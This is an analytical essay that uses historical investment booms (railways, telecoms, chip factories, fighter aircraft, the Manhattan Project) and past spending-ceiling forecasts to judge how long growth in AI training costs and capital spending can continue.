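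Federal energy research in the 1970s lacked that protection. The government increased its budget quickly after the 1973 oil embargo, hoping to produce technologies that private buyers would want. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, the case for many of these technologies weakened and the budget dropped. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress had created to support large projects that industry considered too risky, closed in 1986. Spending on energy research peaked at only 0.1% of GDP, so in this case too the decline began well below what the country could have paid.

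The AI trend depends less on any one decision because developers compete. Congress could stop the Super Collider with one vote, but if one AI developer stopped expanding, another could still train a larger model. However, each developer has less money than the US government, and all of them may depend on the same investors and chip suppliers, so they could slow down together.

AI developers, like the Manhattan Project, spend heavily on physical capacity. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that about 73% of the project's spending up to the end of 1945 went on plant rather than operations, and only 4% on the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bomb. But Oak Ridge went on enriching uranium until the 1980s, whereas AI chips lose much of their value in a few years, so developers have to keep spending just to maintain their capacity. On the other hand,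 a cluster no longer needed for training can serve paying customers, while a half-finished accelerator tunnel has almost no other use.

### A government AI project on the same scale

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how large a training run the United States could carry out if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it did on the Manhattan Project or NASA at their peaks. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025, and NASA at 0.8%, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho used the larger figure and assumed three years of purchases, with 80% of the money going to hardware and price-performance improving by 30% a year. Under these assumptions, a 100-day run at 40% utilization would reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

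As a check, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales and assumed that the government combined most of the AI chips in the United States in one project. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 lies between the two results. That is about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 400 times that of Grok 4, and they put it about two years ahead of the existing trend.

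Berg and Ho did not expect a shortage of electricity to prevent this. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, slightly more than the largest nuclear plant in the world produces. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give the project priority.

The estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support. They acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that such large purchases would raise prices, and that developers need time for smaller test runs before a very large one. Their schedule also depended on purchases beginning in 2025. Colossus 2, the largest known site in November 2026, had about 6% of the computing power the project would need.

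The four largest hyperscalers now plan capital expenditure for 2026 of about three times Berg and Ho's $244 billion, or roughly 2.3% of US GDP, although some of it is for other purposes and other countries. A government project of Apollo's size would therefore add less to total spending than the historical comparison suggests, and it would mainly devote far more of the country's chips to a single run. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and move the trend forward by about a year.

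## Chip factories, aircraft, railways and telecoms

For decades, chipmakers have built fewer factories and air forces have bought fewer fighters as each new one cost more than the last. A government that moved most of its country's AI chips into one project would take this pattern to an extreme. Railways and telecoms networks grew differently, because investors paid for them years before enough customers existed. AI spending resembles both patterns, because the largest training run keeps getting more expensive and companies are building data centers ahead of the revenue.

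### Rock's law

Arthur Rock, an early investor in the chipmaker Intel, observed that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. That is annual growth of 19%, or 0.075 orders of magnitude (OOM). An advanced factory now costs more than $10 billion, according to Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025). Much of the money is spent on machines. One lithography scanner, which projects circuit patterns onto silicon, costs around $200 million, according to IET's *The price of independence*.

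Chip factory costs seem to have grown more slowly in recent decades than Rock's law predicts. Leading factories cost roughly $1–2 billion in the late 1990s. Doubling every four years would have raised that to well over $100 billion by the mid-2020s. The most expensive factories actually cost about $20–30 billion, so the doubling time has been closer to seven years.

Even at the slower rate, most chipmakers dropped out. About two dozen companies made chips at or near the leading edge in the early 2000s, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel did by the mid-2020s. Many of the others now design chips and pay TSMC to make them, which gives TSMC enough orders to fill factories that none of these customers could fill alone. TSMC still typically spends 30–50% of its revenue on capital investment, according to Conversable Economist.

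Customers tolerated the rising cost of chip factories because each new one made computation cheaper, whereas air forces paid more for each new fighter without any such compensation.

### Augustine's law

In 1979 Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive and former Pentagon official, plotted the price of US combat aircraft since the Wright brothers and found that it had quadrupled every ten years. He calculated that, if the trend continued, the entire defense budget would buy one aircraft in 2054.

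Augustine meant this partly as a joke, but his data were real. Johnstone (2022), in *Augustine's Law*, recovered his assumptions from the original charts and compared his forecasts with what happened. Augustine assumed that the price of an aircraft would rise 15% a year and the defense budget 2.5%, so that both would reach about $800 billion in 2054. His trend line gave a price of $6.24 billion per fighter in 2019, 43 times the actual price of $146 million. His forecasts for the slower-growing series were much closer. The one for US economic output was only 7% too high, and the one for the defense budget was about half the actual figure.

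Since 1980, fighter prices have risen about 4% (0.017 OOM) a year, before adjusting for inflation. Johnstone's estimate of the slowdown depends on only three newer aircraft, the F-18E/F, F-22 and F-35.

CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* argues instead that prices have kept growing rapidly. It cites the F-35, which cost $140 million on average when it entered service in 2016, and an official estimate of $300 million for a crewed successor. But these prices fit Johnstone's account better. CSIS describes the original trend as a tenfold rise every 20 years, which is somewhat slower than quadrupling every ten. Johnstone's figures imply a price of about $27 million in 1980. At CSIS's rate, that would have grown to $1.7 billion by 2016, 12 times the price of the F-35. Fighter prices have risen faster than inflation, which keeps the law popular, but much more slowly than the law predicts.

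### How a price can outgrow the budget

Total spending is the price of a unit times the number bought, so in logarithms

growth in unit cost = growth in total spending − growth in number of units

When the number of units falls, the price per unit can rise faster than the budget. Johnstone's data on fighter generations show this. For each generation, he estimated the cost of the hundredth aircraft off the production line, assuming an empty weight of 30,000 pounds. The last column below is that cost multiplied by the yearly production rate.

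| Generation | Average year of entry into service | Cost per fighter (2018 dollars) | Built per year | Yearly spending per type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1950 | $12.0 million | 510 | $6.1 billion |
| 2 | 1957 | $21.2 million | 125 | $2.7 billion |
| 3 | 1965 | $27.4 million | 110 | $3.0 billion |
| 4 | 1977 | $50.7 million | 78 | $4.0 billion |
| 4.5 | 1999 | $80.3 million | 39 | $3.1 billion |
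| 5 | 2011 | $113.2 million | 33 | $3.7 billion |

From the second generation to the fifth, the cost of a fighter rose more than fivefold, while yearly spending on each type rose only 1.4-fold. The services offset about four fifths of the cost increase, measured in orders of magnitude, by buying fewer aircraft. The last column is approximate because real fighters also became heavier and some generations contain only one or two types.

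The Pentagon has also cut planned aircraft orders heavily. It bought 21 B-2 bombers instead of 132, and 187 F-22 fighters instead of 750, according to the Stimson Center's *Welcome to the Defense Death Spiral* (2024). For fiscal year 2025, it planned to buy 86 fighters, 72% fewer than in 1985, by CSIS's count.

Smaller orders can themselves raise prices, because a manufacturer has to spread its overheads over fewer aircraft. Johnstone thought the effect ran mainly the other way, and that the services bought fewer aircraft because prices had risen and the aircraft were better. A 1980 US study rated a fourth-generation fighter as about five times as capable as a first-generation one, so a smaller fleet could do the same work.

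The slowdown after 1980 came mostly from longer gaps between fighter generations. Each generation cost on average 57% more than the one before, and the recent increases were not much smaller than the early ones. But the first four generations arrived within 27 years, and the fifth came 34 years after the fourth. In constant dollars, the cost of a standard fighter grew 5.5% a year over the first period and 2.4% a year over the second. Growth in AI spending could slow in the same way, with each new flagship model costing several times as much as its predecessor but arriving after a longer gap.

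The cost of training runs could also keep growing for a time if the number of developers shrank. Suppose total spending on frontier training grows by a factor of 1.7 a year, like capex in the industry as a whole, while the cost of a single run grows by a factor of 3.5. The number of runs then has to fall by about half each year. Ten developers with one run each would shrink to one in a little over three years, unless they gave training a larger share of their computing budgets. Fighter aircraft took decades to go through a comparable reduction because their costs rose much more slowly.

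### The British railway boom of the 1840s

Air forces and chipmakers mostly bought what their budgets or sales could support, but in Britain in the 1840s, private investors paid for a national railway network because they expected future traffic. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) gives the yearly investment figures and modern estimates of British GDP used to calculate the growth rates and shares in the table.

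| Year | Miles of railway Parliament authorised | Investment (£ million) | Factor on previous year | Share of GDP | Revenue per mile in service (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.6 | 2.4% | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 2.3 | 5.2% | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 1.5 | 7.3% | 2,129 |
| 1848 | – | 33.1 | 0.75 | 5.7% | 1,833 |
| 1849 | – | 24.8 | 0.75 | 4.2% | 1,890 |
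| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 0.53 | 2.5% | 1,918 |
| 1851 | – | 9.9 | 0.76 | 1.8% | 2,090 |

Investment grew almost ninefold in three years, or 0.31 OOM a year, then fell 70% in the next three. A forecaster at the end of 1846 who extended the growth of the previous two years would have predicted investment of about £1.1 billion in 1850. That was twice Britain's GDP and more than 80 times what investors spent.

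The first sign that railway spending would fall was a drop in the miles of line Parliament authorised. A railway company needed an act of Parliament before it could force landowners to sell, and construction usually began about a year later and took several more. Parliament authorised 70% fewer miles in 1847 than in 1846, yet spending rose by almost half as companies built the lines they already had permission for. Share prices were also falling well before spending peaked. Spending was still above its pre-1845 level in 1850, because investors preferred finishing a line for a small return to abandoning it for none.

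Britain's total railway revenue rose every year between 1845 and 1850, from £6.1 million to £12.7 million, but the capital invested almost tripled. Revenue per mile fell 27% from 1845 to 1848, as new lines opened in less promising places or competed with existing ones. In 1848 revenue was less than 5% of the capital invested. After running costs, shareholders earned little or no more than the 3% available on government bonds. Several other shocks hit Britain at about the same time, including a financial panic in 1847, so weak revenue was not the only reason investors stopped paying.

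Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen this, because reliable traffic figures indicated that demand would be too small for the network they were financing. However, an earlier railway boom in the 1830s had looked just as reckless to its critics and had turned out well, which gave investors a reason to dismiss the critics of the second. Some supporters also argued that Britain had spent more than £100 million in a single year fighting Napoleon, so it could surely spend as much on something productive. But whether Britain could find the money had no bearing on whether the railways would earn a return.

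Economic historians disagree about whether railway investors were deluded. Later econometric work found that dividends, growth and risk explained railway share prices throughout the boom, without a bubble. The dispute matters less for forecasting spending than for the history of markets, because investment left its trend within three years either way.

### The telecoms boom and the 100-day claim

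US telecoms companies built long-distance fiber-optic networks in the late 1990s based on an explicit forecast of exponential growth. Their yearly capital spending roughly doubled between 1996 and 2000, to somewhat more than $100 billion or about 1% of US GDP, then roughly halved by 2003. The exact figures depend on which companies are included. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) cites an estimate by Odlyzko that $150 billion was spent on unnecessary networks in the United States and another $50 billion was wasted elsewhere.

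The forecast was for internet traffic to double every 100 days, or grow by a factor of 12.6 (1.1 OOM) a year. By coincidence, the largest training runs were growing at the same rate in 2018, according to OpenAI.

In April 1998, the U.S. Department of Commerce gave the claim official standing in *The Emerging Digital Economy*. The introduction states as fact that "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." A later chapter attributes the claim to UUNET, one of the largest operators of internet backbones, the long-distance links that join local networks. UUNET belonged to the telecoms company WorldCom and clearly stood to benefit from the belief that demand was growing very fast. The Associated Press attributed the figure to the government and did not mention UUNET in its opening lines.

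According to Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a post to a mailing list of network operators, the Commerce Department's source for the claim was a paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. In a further post, Odlyzko added that between 1997 and 2001 O'Dell and his colleague John Sidgmore had mostly been talking about capacity, not traffic, and only about UUNET's own network. Their statements had been misread as describing the growth of internet use worldwide.

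### What Coffman and Odlyzko measured

Until the end of 1994 the US government funded the internet backbone and published detailed traffic statistics. Private companies then took over and kept their figures to themselves. In Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, two researchers at the telephone company AT&T estimated US backbone traffic at the end of 1997 in several independent ways:

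- About 20 million home accounts were online for 25 hours a month and downloaded roughly 5,000 bits per second while connected. That comes to about 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes did, so the total had to be at least 2,000.
- The public exchange points, where networks hand traffic to each other, carried 1,200 terabytes a month. Coffman and Odlyzko assumed that half of all traffic stayed within one company's network, and that 40% of the rest went through private connections. The exchange points then carried 30% of the total, which gives 4,000 terabytes.
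- The carrier MCI reported 170 terabytes a week, and it handled between 20% and 30% of backbone traffic. This implies 2,500 to 3,700 terabytes a month for the whole backbone.

The second method relies on guesses about where traffic flows, but applying the same guesses to mid-1996 gives 1,800 terabytes. Traffic had therefore grown a little more than twofold in a year and a half. If it had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown more than 40-fold.

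Traffic had grown at roughly the claimed rate for a short time. It doubled each year in the early 1990s, then rose about 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, when the web reached the general public. By 1997 it was again doubling about once a year. The Inktomi paper used no data from after 1996, so the growth rate the Commerce Department reported as current had already ended.

In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko showed that the claim that traffic doubled every three months could be refuted without data on later traffic. At that rate, traffic would have grown about 17 million times from its known level at the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, that would be 1.5 million bits per second for each user, day and night. Most people had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

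Coffman and Odlyzko had found a similar inconsistency in Sidgmore's public statements. He said that WorldCom's internet revenue doubled each year while the bandwidth of UUNET's links grew tenfold. Both could be true only if prices had fallen by about a factor of five or UUNET was adding capacity that earned no revenue, and prices had not fallen much.

US backbone traffic grew from about 1,500 terabytes a month in December 1996 to an estimated 20,000 to 35,000 in December 2000. Doubling every year from the 1996 level would have brought it to 24,000 terabytes a month. Doubling every 100 days would have brought it to 37 million, more than 1,000 times the estimated traffic.

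### From a growth rate to an investment case

Network builders used the claim to argue that they were in no danger of overbuilding. James Crowe, the head of the fiber company Level 3 Communications, told financial analysts at a meeting about the third quarter of 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He took this as proof that the supply of fiber in the United States could not meet demand within the next few years. Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate had by then been public for two years.

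The error compounds with each year a company builds ahead of demand. A company that expects traffic to grow 12.6-fold a year and builds two years ahead installs almost 160 times the capacity it needs today. If traffic only doubles each year, that capacity takes more than seven years to fill. The company pays interest on its debt throughout, while competitors who made the same calculation cut prices.

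Adding capacity did not create enough demand to use it. Odlyzko examined the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States, for which complete records existed. Its traffic grew a steady 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001, while its capacity grew 165% a year. When the operators tripled the capacity of the congested link at the end of 1998, traffic grew faster for a short time and then returned to its usual growth rate.

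Coffman and Odlyzko write in *Growth of the Internet* that the crash of 2000 came when investors realised that capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded traffic. WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, went bankrupt in 2002. Traffic kept roughly doubling each year throughout, so, as with the railways, use grew while the companies that had built the networks failed. Carriers apparently left much of the fiber from around 2000 permanently unused because better fiber had come on the market, though they could pull the new fiber through some of the empty conduits.

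It is hard to say how much of the spending the 100-day claim caused. A change in US law in 1996 had opened telephone markets to new competitors, shares of almost any internet company were rising, and traffic really was doubling every year, which was already reason to build a great deal. Odlyzko thought the claim had surely helped inflate the value of optical networking companies. At the very least, it gave investors who doubted a particular network a reason to believe that demand would soon grow enough to support it.

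AI investors have somewhat better information in one respect, because the largest cloud companies publish their capital spending and revenue each quarter. But developers publish little about the computing their customers use, so outsiders again must estimate growth in demand from scattered statements by companies that benefit when that growth sounds fast.

### The precedents next to AI capex

| Case | What grew | OOM per year on the way up | Length of the rise | Peak share of GDP | Afterwards |
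|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | cost of one factory | 0.075 (Rock's law), about 0.04 since the late 1990s | more than 50 years | – | still rising, with three firms left at the leading edge |
| US combat aircraft | price of one aircraft | 0.06 until about 1980 | about 70 years | – | growth slowed to 0.017 |
| British railways, 1840s | yearly investment | 0.31 | 3 years | 7.3% | down 70% in 3 years |
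| US telecoms | yearly investment | about 0.08 | 4 years | about 1% | down by about half in 3 years |
| AI (largest cloud companies) | yearly capex | 0.23 | 3 years so far | about 2.3% so far | – |

The unit costs of chip factories and aircraft rose for decades, but less than a third as fast as AI capex has. Total investment rose for much shorter periods. Railway investment grew faster than AI capex has, but began to fall after three years. Telecoms investment grew more slowly and began to fall after about four. Apollo's budget also grew for four years. Rises that end within five years are therefore common among these cases, but a handful of cases cannot establish a rule.

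The share of GDP at which spending peaked varied too much to serve as a warning level. Relative to the US economy, AI capex is already about twice the telecoms peak, although that figure includes cloud companies' spending abroad and on things other than AI. It is close to the share that railway investment had reached in 1845, and railway spending then more than tripled over two years before peaking. AI capex would pass the railway peak of 7.3% of GDP in about 2029 if it kept growing 70% a year and the US economy grew 5% a year.

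The share of GDP is also a poor guide to who loses money. Individuals paid for nearly all of Britain's railways. Companies with little revenue borrowed to pay for much of the telecoms construction, whereas the largest cloud companies have so far paid for most of their building with money from profitable businesses.

### Booms that levelled off

Railways and telecoms come up in nearly every discussion of AI investment because their booms ended badly. People remember crashes and historians write books about them, while industries that expanded rapidly and then stabilized get less attention. A sample of famous booms therefore overstates how often investment collapses.

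Investors can profit from a boom even when a forecast of its spending fails, as happened with Britain's railways in the 1830s. Investment rose from £1.1 million a year in 1834 to £11.0 million in 1839, or 0.20 OOM a year, and peaked at about 2% of GDP. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes the boom as wildly speculative yet profitable for investors, because the lines attracted enough traffic once they opened. But yearly investment fell 56% by 1843, during a long depression.

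Investment also reached a plateau after the crash of the 1840s. From 1851 to 1860 railway companies invested between £9 million and £13 million a year, about twice as much as in 1844. Odlyzko (2022) reports in *The railway mania of the 1860s* that the next boom, which came soon after, added about as many miles as the 1840s boom. It would have been equally wrong to extrapolate the growth in 1846 and to conclude in 1850 that the railway age was over.

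In more recent industries, spending has levelled off near its peak. TSMC's capital spending roughly doubled from 2020 to 2022, to about $36 billion, then stayed near $30 billion for two years before it rose again. US mobile-phone carriers have spent roughly $25–40 billion a year since about 2010, through two new generations of network. The cloud companies' capital spending dipped slightly in 2023 before its current rise. In each case, most of the money came from companies with large existing revenues, which could slow their spending without going bankrupt.

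How far spending can fall also depends on how long the equipment lasts. A railway or a buried cable lasts for decades, so once it is in place its owner can cut construction to almost nothing and still serve every customer. If AI chips last five years and spending has been growing 70% a year, replacing a fifth of the stock each year costs about 45% of current spending at the original prices, and less as chips get cheaper per operation. Replacement therefore gives AI capex a higher floor than railways had, provided that the existing capacity earns enough to be worth replacing, but spending could still fall by more than half.

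## The argument from a spending ceiling

The cost of the largest training run has been growing by a factor of two to four a year, while the economy that has to pay for it grows by a few percent. If both rates continued, a single run would eventually cost more than anyone could pay. Since 2018, several forecasters have used this observation to calculate a date by which the growth has to stop. Their argument runs:

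1. Spending on the largest project grows much faster than the economy.
2. No company or government will spend more than some share of national output on one project.
3. Hardware does not get cheaper fast enough to keep compute growing at the same rate on a fixed budget.
4. Growth in compute therefore has to slow by the time the cost of a run reaches that share.

A cost of C₀ that grows by g orders of magnitude (OOM) per year reaches a ceiling L when C₀ · 10^(gt) = L. Solving for t gives

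years left = log₁₀(L / C₀) / g

The date when spending reaches the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the ceiling, so even a large change in the ceiling moves the date only a little. Halving the growth rate doubles the time left, because that time is inversely proportional to the growth rate.

### One percent of US GDP

Grok 4 cost an estimated $500 million in July 2025. One percent of US GDP is about $310 billion, which is 620 times as much, or 2.79 OOM. The table shows how many years spending would take to close that gap at three growth rates: the 0.2 OOM per year that Epoch AI published in 2023 for large-scale systems, 0.38 from Cottier and colleagues, and 0.54 from Epoch AI's current dashboard. It also covers ceilings ten times lower and ten times higher.

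| Growth in cost (OOM per year) | 0.1% of GDP | 1% of GDP | 10% of GDP | Added by a tenfold higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.0 years (2034) | 14.0 years (2039) | 19.0 years (2044) | 5.0 years |
| 0.38 | 4.7 years (2030) | 7.3 years (2032) | 10.0 years (2035) | 2.6 years |
| 0.54 | 3.3 years (2028) | 5.2 years (2030) | 7.0 years (2032) | 1.9 years |

At the fastest growth rate, raising the assumed ceiling on a single training run from 1% to 10% of a country's output delays the date when spending reaches the ceiling by less than two years. Switching from the fastest growth rate to the slowest, with the ceiling kept at 1%, delays it by almost nine years.

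Changing the assumed present cost affects the dates about as little as changing the ceiling. If Grok 4 cost $150 million, the middle date would be about a year and a half later, and if it cost $2 billion, about a year and a half earlier. However, the table extrapolates from July 2025, and no later run has a higher public estimate. If the highest estimate were still $500 million in November 2026, every date would be 16 months later.

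The ceiling also grows with the economy. If it grows by c OOM per year, the divisor becomes g − c. Real economic growth of 2% a year is 0.009 OOM per year, which delays the date when spending reaches the ceiling by about seven months at the slowest rate of spending growth and by one or two months at the others.

A harder problem is deciding which spending the ceiling applies to. The final run is a small part of what a developer spends on a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. If the ceiling of 1% of GDP applies to the whole project and the final run takes a tenth of that spending, the run's ceiling is 0.1% of GDP, and the first column of dates applies.

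Applying the ceiling to a developer's entire compute bill brings the date much closer. Anthropic's bill is about $40 billion a year and, if it keeps growing fourfold annually, would reach $310 billion, or 1% of GDP, around the start of 2028. Industry capex has already passed that level, at about 2.3% of GDP. A ceiling of 1% of GDP therefore gives dates ranging from the past to 2039, depending on which spending it limits.

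The premise about hardware is weaker than when forecasters first used it. In 2018, compute was growing by about 1 OOM per year, so even rapid progress in chips offset only a quarter of that growth. Compute now grows by 0.70 OOM per year and price-performance by 0.17. If price-performance improved twice as fast, cost would grow by 0.36 OOM per year instead of 0.53, and the time left before cost reaches 1% of GDP would rise from 5.3 years to 7.8, a longer delay than a tenfold higher ceiling would give.

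### Carey's estimate of 3.5 to 10 years

Ryan Carey made the argument in July 2018, two months after OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest runs was doubling every 3.5 months. Carey assumed that the price of a computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, and concluded that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He used $10 million for AlphaGo Zero as the present cost of the largest experiment.

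He used two spending ceilings. For a government, the ceiling was $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, which rising costs would reach in 5 to 6 years. For a private company, it was $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, which costs would reach in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. If special-purpose chips made computation 1,000 times cheaper on top of the usual progress, the trend could last another 3 to 4 years. Together, these estimates gave his overall range of 3.5 to 10 years.

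He calculated that compute took 0.97 years to grow tenfold, but then mistakenly used 0.97 as the number of orders of magnitude it grew per year. The correct times for a tenfold rise in cost are 1.05 to 1.28 years, so his published estimates are 7–9% too long. His 1% figure for the Manhattan Project was also more than twice the project's actual share in any one year. Replacing it with 0.4% would bring the government date forward by only about six months. Errors of this size change the argument's dates only slightly, which is part of its appeal.

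The trend did not last. Carey's published rates imply that the largest experiment would have cost between $23 billion and $140 billion by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and correcting the slip doubles both figures. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million.

Carey's $10 million for AlphaGo Zero includes earlier experiments as well as the final run, which he thought had cost around $3 million by itself, while GPT-4's $40 million covers only the final run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, so the comparable figure for GPT-4 is perhaps $50–160 million. Carey's lowest projection is still more than 140 times the top of that range, and almost 30 times the $800 million it cost to buy GPT-4's hardware.

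By Carey's measure, cost grew by roughly 0.15 to 0.26 OOM per year from 2018 to 2023, compared with the 0.72 to 0.89 he had projected from the trend. Most of the slowdown came early. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, an online essay, points out that the compute of the largest run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021. By then, staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times as large as GPT-3, costing $0.2–1.5 billion.

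Few people recognized this at the time. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had told a House committee that he expected the growth to continue for five years on existing kinds of hardware. Carey called that bold, because private companies would no longer be able to afford it by then. In March 2019 *On AI and Compute* repeated Carey's calculation and estimated that the trend could continue for about two and a half more years. It projected that an experiment on the trendline in late 2019 would cost roughly $700 million. The record training cost that December was $4 million, for OpenAI Five. The post also warned that the trend might already have ended, since a company that spends more on AI may have to take the money from other research.

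Carey had said "at most", so his forecast was correct. Growth stalled when the largest runs cost around $10 million or less, about a two-thousandth of what he thought a company could pay. A ceiling of $2 billion, or of $2 trillion, would have given an equally correct forecast, so the forecast's success is no evidence of where the ceiling is.

### The CSET projection

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, compared the same trendline with a series of expensive projects instead of choosing one ceiling. They started from a cost of $450 million at the end of 2021 and at first held the price of compute constant. On those assumptions, a single run would cost as much as

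- the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion), by October 2022
- the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023
- a year of the Apollo program ($450 billion) by October 2024
- the whole US economy by June 2026.

Allowing for hardware improvement moved the last date to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

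Lohn and Musser wrongly put the Apollo program at 2.2% of GDP a year. Its peak was under 0.5%, and 2.2% is probably its share of federal spending. At a growth rate of 1.06 orders of magnitude per year, this fivefold error moves the date when spending reaches the ceiling by only eight months.

Lohn and Musser also applied the argument to chips. They estimated that by December 2025 a training run on the trendline would occupy every AI chip in every cloud data center for three years. If they had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, the date would move to December 2026.

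They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and thought it might already have broken. GPT-3 was below the trend line, and so would be a one-trillion-parameter model whose cost Nvidia researchers had estimated. This assessment was right, and more useful than another calculation of when the money would run out.

They were less successful at predicting the prospects for compute in general than the end of this trend. They expected compute to keep growing, but thought that AI progress would depend more on better algorithms and specific applications. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later added that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Yet Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 had five years earlier. It cost around $500 million, close to what the trendline had given for the end of 2021. Developers were three and a half years behind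 a trend that was impossible to sustain, but they were still increasing their spending very quickly.

### Cotra's slow approach to 1%

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" is the best-known forecast with a built-in spending ceiling. It estimated when someone could afford enough compute to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* explains that this date depends on hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and willingness to spend.

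For willingness to spend, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, she then estimated how much companies would pay for a whole project and what fraction of that would go to the final run, and concluded that spending would double every two years until 2040. She expected growth to slow after that until spending reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and then to match GDP growth of 3% a year.

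Her doubling time equals 0.15 OOM per year. One percent of US GDP in 2025 was about $240 billion in the 2020 dollars she used. If that ceiling rises 3% a year, the formula gives 17 years until spending reaches it, or about 2042. Her own curve bends gradually and reaches the ceiling later.

Cotra's spending forecast was fairly accurate for its first five years. Her figure of $1 billion for 2025 was about twice Grok 4's estimated cost, a small error given that the largest runs cost a few million dollars when she made the forecast. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, draws on John Crox's comparison of her forecasts with Epoch AI's data. It finds that Cotra was pretty close on willingness to spend and the price of compute, and that her timelines were too long mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She assumed about 30% a year, while Epoch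 AI estimated 200%.

None of this tests the ceiling, because spending would not approach it until the 2040s. The doubling time is easier to test, and the next few years of spending data should be enough to do so. On Cotra's path, spending would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to about $5.7 billion in 2030. If spending instead grew by 0.38 OOM per year from Grok 4, it would pass $5.7 billion in spring 2028.

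*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* objects that Cotra's spending path rests on many assumptions. One is that companies can see a clear incentive to build a transformative model, which the essay regards as an upper bound rather than a median case. Another objection is that the spending ceiling may be too low, because multinational companies earn money worldwide and national GDP may be the wrong base. The world economy is almost four times the size of the US economy, so using it instead would add about four years on Cotra's slow path.

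### A return to the older trend

In Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* (2022), Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla replaced the single end date with a probability distribution. They assumed that training compute, which was then doubling about every six months, would eventually return to its pre-deep-learning rate of doubling about every 20 months. To estimate when growth would slow, they repeated Carey's analysis with their own lower estimate of compute growth.

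| Scenario | Time for a tenfold fall in the price of compute | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast trend lasts until | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | almost none | about 2030 | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 3 | about 2034 | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | about 2040 | 5% |

The years-left formula reproduces all three dates with Carey's $200 billion ceiling and a starting cost of about $12–15 million. These dates are later than Carey's mainly because growth is slower, at 0.60 OOM per year instead of 1.03.

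In their simulations, the growth rate moves from the fast trend to the slow one along a smooth curve, so even the median path slows before the date in the table. It rises by 0.55 OOM per year from 2025 to 2030, by 0.38 in the 2030s and by 0.28 in the 2040s. A gradual slowdown is more realistic than a trend that continues at full speed and then stops abruptly, though the data did not determine the shape of the curve.

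For 2025, Epoch AI projected that the largest run would use 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. The largest known run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ according to Epoch AI, more than three times the top of the range. Reading "2025" as the start of the year explains only part of the gap, since compute only doubles in six months. The projection was therefore somewhat too shallow, whereas Carey's trend, which used the same ceiling, was far too steep. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla had warned that their extrapolation was naive and not their best guess.

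| Forecast | Growth in cost (OOM per year) | Ceiling | Latest end of the trend | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, private company | 0.72–0.89 | $20 billion | 2022–2023 | trend had ended by 2021 |
| Carey, government | 0.72–0.89 | $200 billion | 2023–2024 | trend had ended by 2021 |
| Cotra | 0.15 from 2025 | 1% of GDP | 2040s | starting cost within a factor of about 2 |
| Lohn and Musser | 0.91–1.06 | US GDP | 2026–2027 | trend had already ended |
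| Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla | 0.35–0.52 (implied) | $200 billion (implied) | 2030–2040 | compute in 2025 above the projected range |

### How much the bound can tell a forecaster

A forecaster can use the ceiling argument to rule out extreme extrapolations, such as a log-linear fit that gives a $90 trillion training run in 2035. But the one trend that has ended did so more than three orders of magnitude below the private ceiling. The Superconducting Super Collider also failed far below a spending ceiling, at less than 0.02% of GDP a year. If a trend can stop anywhere between its present level and the ceiling, the formula gives the latest possible date for it to stop, not the most likely one.

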